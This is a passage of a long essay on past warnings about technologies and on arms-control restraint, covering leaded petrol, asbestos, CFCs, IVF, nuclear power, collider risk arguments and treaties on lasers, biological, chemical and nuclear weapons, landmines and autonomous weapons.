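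Leaded petrol had left the American market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021. The sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* repeats this figure. The average loss was between two and three points per person, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves.

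The worldwide figures are less certain. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) credits the end of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saving $2.45 trillion a year. ScienceAlert traces the dollar figure to a 2010 study, so it can't reflect what happened after Algeria's decision. Even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, ignoring Clark and Henderson would still have been a terrible mistake.

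### Asbestos

The delay over asbestos was longer, and officials had better evidence from the start. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged like glass under a microscope. In 1930 two government investigators, Edward Merewether and Charles Price, published a study of 363 asbestos workers, about a quarter of whom had scarred lungs. Britain introduced dust controls the next year, but they covered only parts of the industry.

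The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked heavy asbestos exposure to lung cancer in 1955. Five years later, doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to asbestos, and some had never worked with it but had lived near the mines. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. Around 5,000 people a year in Great Britain still die of asbestos-related diseases, because these can take several decades to appear.

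In the asbestos chapter of the agency's first volume, David Gee and Morris Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate of the harm caused by a late ban. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. If it had done so in 1965, when reports about mesothelioma were spreading, it would have had some 34,000 fewer victims and saved €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. The estimate assumes that adequate substitutes existed in 1965. They did for most building materials, but this is doubtful for some other uses, such as certain brakes and seals.

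Asbestos also shows how much harm partial regulation can do. The 1931 rules addressed the disease doctors understood, lung scarring from heavy dust. They did nothing for people exposed to smaller doses outside the regulated jobs, and they made it easier to think the problem was solved.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as a safe replacement for the toxic and flammable gases in refrigerators. They really were safe to breathe. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the same stability was dangerous high in the atmosphere. CFCs would survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where strong ultraviolet light would break chlorine atoms off them. Each chlorine atom would then destroy ozone without being used up:

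Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases chlorine that can start the first one again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer.

When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978 anyway. In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required them only to halve CFC production, but later amendments required them to phase it out.

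Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues later simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. CHE (2013), a set of slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, puts the benefit of action at 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million cataracts avoided. These numbers assume that people would otherwise have kept producing CFCs whatever happened. More likely, the damage would have forced them to stop at some point, so the protocol probably made them stop decades sooner.

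The warning about CFCs came early enough to prevent most of the harm, but the Antarctic ozone hole will probably last until the 2060s because CFCs already in the air take so long to break down. One reason the warning succeeded is that manufacturers could develop substitutes and keep making refrigerators.

### IVF

A few years before the warning about CFCs, critics were calling for a halt to in vitro fertilisation. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe wanted to fertilise eggs outside the body so that infertile women could have children. At a meeting in Washington in 1971, James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, told Edwards that he would have to accept infanticide, since some of the babies might be badly deformed. Leon Kass, long before his essay on repugnance, argued that doctors had no right to expose a child to unknown risks for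 its parents' sake. In 1972 the Journal of the American Medical Association published an article by the theologian Paul Ramsey demanding a ban, and an editorial calling for a moratorium.

Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe, so they continued with private money. Louise Brown, the first child conceived through IVF, was born healthy on 25 July 1978. Well over 10 million more have been born since. On average they have slightly higher rates of birth defects and are more often premature, partly because doctors used to transfer several embryos at once, which produced many twins and triplets. The great majority are healthy, and nothing like Watson's prediction has happened.

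His worry was reasonable in 1971. Mice and rabbits conceived by IVF had seemed normal, but no monkey was born that way until 1983. If doctors had waited for successful tests on monkeys, as some critics wanted, they would have delayed Brown's birth by at least five years. But the possible harm was limited, unlike the harm from lead, because if the first few babies had been deformed, doctors would have known within months and could have stopped.

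The United States stayed cautious for much longer. A 1975 rule barred the federal government from paying for IVF research until an ethics board had reviewed it. The board found in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it, so nobody could get the required review. Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Less than three years later it banned federal funding for any research that creates or destroys human embryos, and it has renewed that ban every year since.

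None of this stopped IVF. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981, and private clinics spread across the country. The funding ban mainly held back research that could have made the clinics' work safer and more successful, even though one of the fears about IVF was that it would harm children.

### What caution has cost

The harm from too much caution can only be estimated, and each estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened with less caution.

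The largest figures concern nuclear power. In a 2013 paper, Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated how many people would have died if fossil fuels, mostly coal, had supplied the electricity that reactors generated between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the amount of electricity by the number of deaths each source causes per unit, chiefly through air pollution. They calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths and caused about 4,900. Benjamin Sovacool and other energy researchers objected that renewable energy and greater efficiency could have replaced some of the reactors. That objection is fair when applied to the future, but in the 1970s the usual alternative to a reactor was a coal plant.

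Kharecha and Hansen measured the benefit of reactors that people built, which is different from the harm caused by not building more. Germany offers a more direct test, because it shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate what each would have produced had the reactors stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, most of it from some 1,100 additional deaths from air pollution. The version they published in a journal in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion.

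That is a big change for one study, and much of the total depends on the monetary value economists put on a life. Even the lowest figure is still far above what Jarvis and colleagues think Germany saved by reducing accident risk and waste. The shutdown looks like a mistake unless a major accident was much more likely, or would have been much worse, than they assumed.

It is harder to establish how far fear stopped new reactors. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts, a group that studies how societies handle powerful technologies, blames safety rules for a tenfold rise in American construction costs. Hansen and Tickner point instead to inflation, expensive borrowing and weak demand for electricity. By September 1974, more than four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had already delayed or cancelled many of the 191 reactors they had planned.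 Both accounts can be partly right, since rules that lengthen construction add more to costs when interest rates are high.

Warnings about nuclear power correctly identified a danger, and accidents did happen at Chernobyl and Fukushima. But many people who heeded the warnings failed to compare that danger with the danger from coal, so premise 1 of the argument set out earlier held but premise 2 didn't.

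Golden rice, a crop genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A, is a more doubtful example. Lack of the vitamin blinds and kills many poor children. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that ten years of delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone. They assumed that farmers could have started growing the rice around 2002 and that opposition to modified crops prevented this.

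The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this. In 2016 they argued that golden rice was late mainly because breeders couldn't get it to yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew. The first version, announced in 2000, also contained so little of the nutrient that scientists had to produce a much richer one, which they did in 2005. If so, a large part of those 1.4 million years would have been lost even without opposition. Opposition did matter later, when protesters destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013 and a court there revoked the crop's permits in 2024, less than three years after the government approved it.

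In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates in a post that such trials might have brought forward COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and between billions and trillions of dollars. The writer warns that some of the post is speculative and sounds more confident than he is.

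The month is the weakest part of the estimate. Before researchers could infect anyone, they had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus and find the right dose, and British researchers didn't infect their first volunteers until March 2021. Pfizer began its large conventional trial in July 2020 and had a result in November, partly because so many people were catching the disease. A challenge trial would have had to start very early to beat that. Vaccine was also in short supply for months after approval, so an earlier result wouldn't have brought every dose forward. Still, the epidemic was killing more than 10,000 people a day that winter, so even a week would have mattered a great deal.

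AI Impacts also argues that regulators can be overly cautious because they take the blame if they approve something harmful, but almost nobody blames them for holding back something good. Hansen and Tickner argue that officials instead prefer to overlook hazards, because admitting one invites demands for action and fights with industry. The two pressures probably apply to different products. A new drug or reactor needs permission before anyone can use it, so an anxious official can wait. Leaded petrol was already on sale and making money, so an official who wanted to stop it had to prove it was harmful.

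### Dangers that people could calculate

Some warnings are about events that nobody could learn about by trial and error. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found that this wouldn't happen, because air that hot would radiate its energy away too fast to sustain the reaction.

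Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a report dated August 1946. Five atomic bombs had exploded by then, the first in the Trinity test a year earlier. They assumed that nitrogen fused about as readily as it conceivably could. Even then, the energy lost exceeded the energy produced at every temperature, though only by a factor of about 1.6 at the closest point. They thought the reaction couldn't sustain itself, but they also wrote that the complexity of the argument and its lack of experimental support made further work "highly desirable".

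Critics of particle colliders raised similar fears half a century later. Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together at very high energies, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a lump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The usual reply is that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

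That reply has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision could be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore considered several possibilities in their 2008 safety case. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would very probably carry an electric charge, and matter would slow the charged ones made by cosmic rays enough to trap them in the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

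Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a number like that at face value. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of that is usually much larger than the tiny probability it produces. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

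P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, so the real risk is about 1,000 times the reported figure.

Mistakes of this sort happen. Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, a bomb test that was far more powerful than its designers expected. They also cite the safety argument for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York. Physicists had relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions were safe. But as with the record of past inventions, survivors would see no catastrophe in their past even if the risk were high. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw. They corrected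 the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the existing safety report wasn't enough to justify starting the Large Hadron Collider. They supposed that people would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that meant accepting a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million of a disaster that killed everyone. If the chance of a flaw in the report was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

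This last step is the part of their argument most open to doubt. A flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the danger likely. For the Earth to be destroyed, the collider would have to make black holes that were stable, electrically neutral and able to swallow the planet, and dense stars would somehow have to survive such holes. Someone could reasonably put the probability of all this far below 0.15 per cent, but they would be relying on a judgement about physics and could no longer claim a figure anything like 10⁻⁴⁰. Either way, Ord and colleagues are right to recommend having a separate team attack the safety argument and looking for a second argument that would hold if the first failed.

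Their reasoning also applies to very confident warnings. If someone presents a long argument that a technology has a 99.9 per cent chance of causing disaster, a possible flaw in the argument lowers that figure, just as it raises a tiny one.

### What separated the true alarms

Clark, Deane, and Molina and Rowland each started from a harmful effect that somebody had already observed. Doctors had seen lead poisoning for centuries, Deane had seen sick workers, and chemists knew from the laboratory that chlorine destroys ozone. They had to predict the same harm at a different dose or in a different place. The false alarms required a larger jump, from rats to people for saccharin, or from the handling of an embryo to a deformed child. The size of the jump is an imperfect test, since a sensible person in 1977 might well have thought the step from rats to people was small.

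The builders' responses to the warnings are also informative. Midgley gave assurances without data, and the industry then controlled most of the research. Bethe and Giddings offered calculations that other physicists could check. An unsupported assurance gives no reason to think a warning is wrong, though it doesn't prove the warning right.

The size and drama of a predicted harm are poor guides to whether the warning is right. Predictions of burning skies, black holes and deformed babies did not come true, while lead and asbestos killed people slowly and undramatically. But this comparison is biased against the most extreme warnings, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

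Hansen and Tickner's table doesn't give a single percentage for false alarms, because the share depends on which cases are counted. The four cases that met their definition of a false alarm make up 5 per cent of all 88 cases, and 12.5 per cent of the 32 in which the evidence showed that the risk was either real or false. Counting the 11 alarms on which no government acted as false too raises the share to 35 per cent. If another 32 cases that are still unsettled all proved harmless, it would be 63 per cent. Some of the 11 were real dangers, so these figures are only rough limits.

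All of these results also describe a list of warnings that critics had singled out as false. Nobody has a list of every warning, including those that people soon forgot, and there is no obvious way to count them. Ten newspaper articles about one pesticide could count as ten warnings or one. Warnings that people heeded completely would also be hard to classify, because they can look just like false alarms. Even a reliable average over sweeteners, pesticides and building materials would be a poor guide to a technology that works differently from any of them.

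## Weapons that states agreed not to build

Weapons come closer to the Torment Nexus than anything else people build, because their purpose is to do harm. Someone who warns against a weapon can therefore easily defend premise 1. The disputes are over premise 2, since a weapon that kills enemies may also protect its owners, and premise 4, since a country that gives one up may leave it to its rivals. Weapons bans are a hard test of whether restraint lasts, because the states that sign them often distrust each other.

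States usually don't restrain themselves from building weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) examine attempts at arms control, from the medieval crossbow to cluster munitions, to explain the exceptions. They think success depends on how much states want a ban and whether it is practical. States weigh a weapon's military value, which matters most, against its "perceived horribleness". A ban is practical if the rule is clear, states can obey it and check whether others do, and not too many of them have to agree.

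### Blinding lasers

In 1973, Sweden first proposed a ban on lasers that blind soldiers, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The committee then held four meetings of experts to find out whether the weapons were real and what they would do to people.

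Governments that wanted blinding lasers objected that it is better to be blind than dead. Scharre and Lamberth admit they see no obvious answer. But the objection works only if lasers would replace bullets. The Red Cross expected them to spread widely as small arms, and if soldiers carried them as well as guns, the lasers would blind people in addition to those killed by guns.

In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, was advertising a laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was about to buy one that fitted on a rifle, so nobody could still call the weapons science fiction. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry. The United States had been the only country to oppose a new protocol outright at the preparatory talks in January, but it changed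 its policy on 1 September. A Pentagon official quoted by Arkin said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

Six weeks later, in Vienna, governments adopted a protocol that bans using or transferring lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not making them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four replied that this would require inspections, which they had no time to negotiate. The protocol also exempts blindness that soldiers cause incidentally, including when they aim lasers at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption can't excuse aiming a laser at someone's binoculars, since the laser would blind the person holding them and leave the binoculars unharmed.

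States mostly went further than the ban's text required. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser, a $250 million programme, about a month after the Army awarded the first production contract. Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product too, and in 1996 Doswald-Beck knew of no other programme still running. In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth thought the ban had worked remarkably well.

Armies gave up little by agreeing not to use blinding lasers. They could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily, and they still had guns. But officials hadn't always thought the loss would be small. By 1992 the Army, the Marines and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons. The weapons hadn't changed much by September 1995, so the campaign against them had apparently changed what officials thought they needed.

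### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do so. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been telling officials that germ weapons added almost nothing to the American nuclear arsenal, while developing them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. Nixon ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limit research to defence. He didn't need to trust the Soviet Union to do the same, because he could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

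The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes it as the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, and lists 187 member states. The convention has no inspectors. Governments pass their own laws against the weapons and, since 1987, have been expected to submit annual reports about their laboratories. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

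The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. It hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson, who investigated in the 1980s, found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson then went to Sverdlovsk with a team and showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

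If Meselson could get this wrong, the convention gave outsiders little chance of detecting a violation. It did just as little to show that a country was complying. Ken Alibek, who had been second-in-command at Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found no evidence of it.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes this as a general obstacle, because inspections that can reassure a rival can also show it where to attack.

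The Soviet Union deceived the United States for two decades, but it is hard to find anything the United States lost by giving up its own weapons. The Soviet Union never used its stocks in a war, and an American arsenal would hardly have persuaded it to dismantle them.

### Chemical weapons

At The Hague in 1899, most states promised not to fire shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate Alfred Mahan, a naval officer, refused. He said that no such shell yet existed, that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that it made no sense to forbid choking men with gas while allowing navies to drown them by the hundred.

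In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban on gas shells didn't cover. Other armies soon used gas too, and it killed roughly 90,000 soldiers by the end of the war. Scharre and Lamberth use this example to show how hard it is to write rules for a weapon that nobody has used yet. The delegates had foreseen the danger but not how an army would deliver the gas. The laser protocol avoided this mistake by banning a purpose, permanent blinding, instead of a particular device.

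The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let countries keep it, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union said they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the rule. In the Second World War the main European powers had large stocks but didn't use them on each other's armies. Germany murdered people with gas in its camps, Italy had used it in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, all against victims who couldn't retaliate with gas. Fear of retaliation seems to have protected soldiers far better than the law did.

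The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans possession as well, and its inspectors visit military sites and chemical factories. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline. This is probably the most impressive disarmament so far, because the weapons already existed, armies had trained to use them, and rivals watched each other destroy them.

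Inspectors can only check what they know about, though. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American attack, after a nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017 and 2018. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the inspectorate said that more than 100 sites might be connected with the old programme. Scharre and Lamberth say that Assad used gas without fear of retribution. This slightly overstates the case, because American missiles hit Syria after both attacks, but his victims couldn't retaliate in kind.

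*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observes that even the most successful prohibitions haven't stopped rogue regimes or terrorists. This is tolerable with poison gas because a few violations kill hundreds or thousands of people, not everyone.

### The atomic bomb

States had no agreement against building the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who began work on it feared that Germany would build one first, but by the end of 1944 the Allies had captured papers showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

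Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, joined the atomic bomb project only because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He left in December 1944, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist to quit for reasons of conscience before the bomb was finished. In a 1985 essay, he tried to explain why the others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work and put off the moral questions until after the test. Others thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some worried about their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

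The Trinity test took place seven months after Rotblat left, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. He was one physicist among thousands, so he was easy to replace. The result might have been different if the project's leading scientists had stopped together, but they never tried. They had started because of the German threat, and by the time it disappeared they had found other reasons to continue.

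In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard, sent the government a warning. It was too late to argue against building the bomb, so the Franck Report argued against dropping it on Japan without notice. It recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries. The scientists wrote that other countries would have their own bombs within a few years, because the science was no secret, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to control an arms race. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

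The Franck Report correctly warned of a nuclear arms race and was ignored. But it is doubtful that the bomb demonstration it proposed would have prevented the race, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project.

Later treaties limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many that could have built them, such as West Germany and Japan, relied instead on an American promise to defend them.

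American and Soviet negotiators also agreed limits on missiles, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. But none of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers has given up its bombs, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s in exchange for assurances about its borders, which Russia broke in 2014. Although Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, its experience is unlikely to encourage other governments to disarm.

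### Anti-personnel mines

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers deadlocked over mines, its intended main subject. Campaigners and the Red Cross had been collecting evidence that mines kept killing farmers and children for decades after wars ended. Canada then invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty has no routine inspections, but members must report their stocks, and they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

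For more than 25 years, no country left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in late 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, all because they feared Russia. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, said in UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* that Ukraine had slowed the Russian invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. She argued that there would be mines on Polish soil in any future war anyway, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

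Her figure comes from a politician defending a decision, and mines were only one of the things that slowed the Russian columns. Poland could also have kept using anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows. But Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, so it is hard to argue that mines have no military value. For a country with a long border and a larger, hostile neighbour that isn't bound by the ban, giving them up means losing a valuable defence.

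Ukraine can't withdraw in the same way, because under the treaty a country at war has to wait until the fighting ends. It says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada and the UN say the treaty doesn't permit this.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals can't explain that figure, because about half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty. They were the two worst-affected countries, with 1,891 and 1,602 casualties, according to the news agency AFP in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland plans to be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mail.ru's *СМИ*, so its new mines may stay in storage.

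The mine ban still has about 162 members, and Lebanon joined in 2026 in the middle of a conflict. But the five countries that left were among the members with the most reason to want mines, which suggests that some of the others have kept their promise because they have little use for mines. The five did at least give other countries warning by leaving openly, whereas the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it.

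### Autonomous weapons

The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when. Critics warn that such weapons could kill unlawfully, leave nobody accountable and spread to armed groups and criminals. Governments have been discussing them in Geneva for 13 years, under the convention that produced the laser protocol.

In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to follow the report with a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries also wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's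 *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the convention's 128 members decide by consensus.

After negotiating through the night, the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open", as quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations only a month earlier.

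The blinding laser ban succeeded partly because armies hadn't begun to rely on the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre think early bans can be easier for this reason, but armies are coming to rely more on autonomous weapons every year. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be extremely hard to monitor, since two identical drones may run different software. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will be even harder to check than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many civilian uses.

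A rule that a human must approve every attack might also be abandoned in wartime, as the rules for submarines were. Before the First World War, maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship and ensure its crew's safety before sinking it. German submarines mostly obeyed at first. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage, concealment, and Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. By 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Governments restated the rule in 1930 and 1936, but the US Navy abandoned it in 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

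A drone that has to wait for permission to attack can become useless when the enemy jams its radio. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This would be clearer, though no easier to verify.

Some observers have suggested negotiating a treaty outside the UN framework, as Canada did for landmines, so that three countries couldn't hold up the rest. Such a treaty might discourage other countries from using the weapons, but Russia and the United States would probably not join, and members that feared Russia would have to decide, as Poland did, whether to stay in.

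### Comparing the cases

The table sums up the conditions that each attempt faced. The ratings are rough.

| Weapon | Military value | Substitutes | Can rivals check? | Who can build it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Dazzling lasers, guns | Hardly | Several states in 1995 | Ban has held |
| Biological | Low for nuclear powers | Nuclear weapons | Hardly | Many states | One huge secret violation |
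| Chemical | Moderate | Conventional weapons | Yes, if declared | Many states | Declared stocks gone, some use |
| Nuclear | Very high | An ally's protection | Fairly well | Few states | Spread limited, nine owners |
| Anti-personnel mines | High on a threatened border | Anti-vehicle mines, in part | Partly | Almost any state | Five withdrawals |
| Autonomous | Probably high | Remote control, unless jammed | Hardly | Many states, perhaps armed groups | No ban |

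Military value explains most of these results. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, yet states destroyed their gas and kept their nuclear weapons. But this explanation becomes circular if people judge a weapon useless because states gave it up. Gas has some value even when nobody releases it, because the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. The Pentagon concluded that it didn't need blinding lasers only after Congress and journalists had begun asking about them.

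Verification explains less than one might expect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that required it. The ban on blinding lasers has held without verification, probably because a secret stock of them couldn't win a war. Inspections matter much more when one hidden violation could be decisive. The number of states able to build a weapon matters too, but nuclear weapons still exist even though few states can build them. Six cases that differ in several ways at once can't show how much each factor contributed.

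People who want dangerous technologies left unbuilt can fairly say that rival powers have given up whole classes of weapons, including some they had already stockpiled in large numbers, and that a ban can save many lives even if it is sometimes broken. But proving that a weapon is horrible isn't enough to make states give it up, since almost everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are horrible and some states still keep them.

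Sceptics about warnings can point to expanding bullets, which the powers also banned at The Hague in 1899. Armies still mostly avoid them in war, but police forces prefer them, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander. So governments sometimes ban what seems cruel without showing that it does more harm than the alternatives. Soldiers had other bullets, so they lost little from this ban. People would lose much more if governments made the same mistake about a technology with large civilian benefits.

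The view that refusing changes little fits Rotblat's case very well and Poland's fairly well, but it doesn't fit the lasers. The United States was the main opponent of the laser ban. After it changed its position, states agreed on a protocol within six weeks, and the rival Chinese product apparently went off the market. A refusal has more effect when it comes from a country that others are watching. Even then it may not be enough, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed Nixon's decision but kept making the weapons it banned.

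## Scientists' moratoria and what makes restraint hold

Armies that gave up gas or blinding lasers still had other weapons, but scientists who give up a line of research may be giving up a cure, and nobody knows beforehand how good it would have been. Even so, biologists have several times stopped work that excited them. Their best-known attempt was a moratorium (an agreed halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met) that grew out of a worry about a monkey virus.

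### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to test whether the bacterium *E. coli* would take up genes from SV40, a virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard about the plan urged him to drop it, and he did so early in 1972, as Peterson recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Many people entering the field were, like Berg, biochemists who had never learned how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves.

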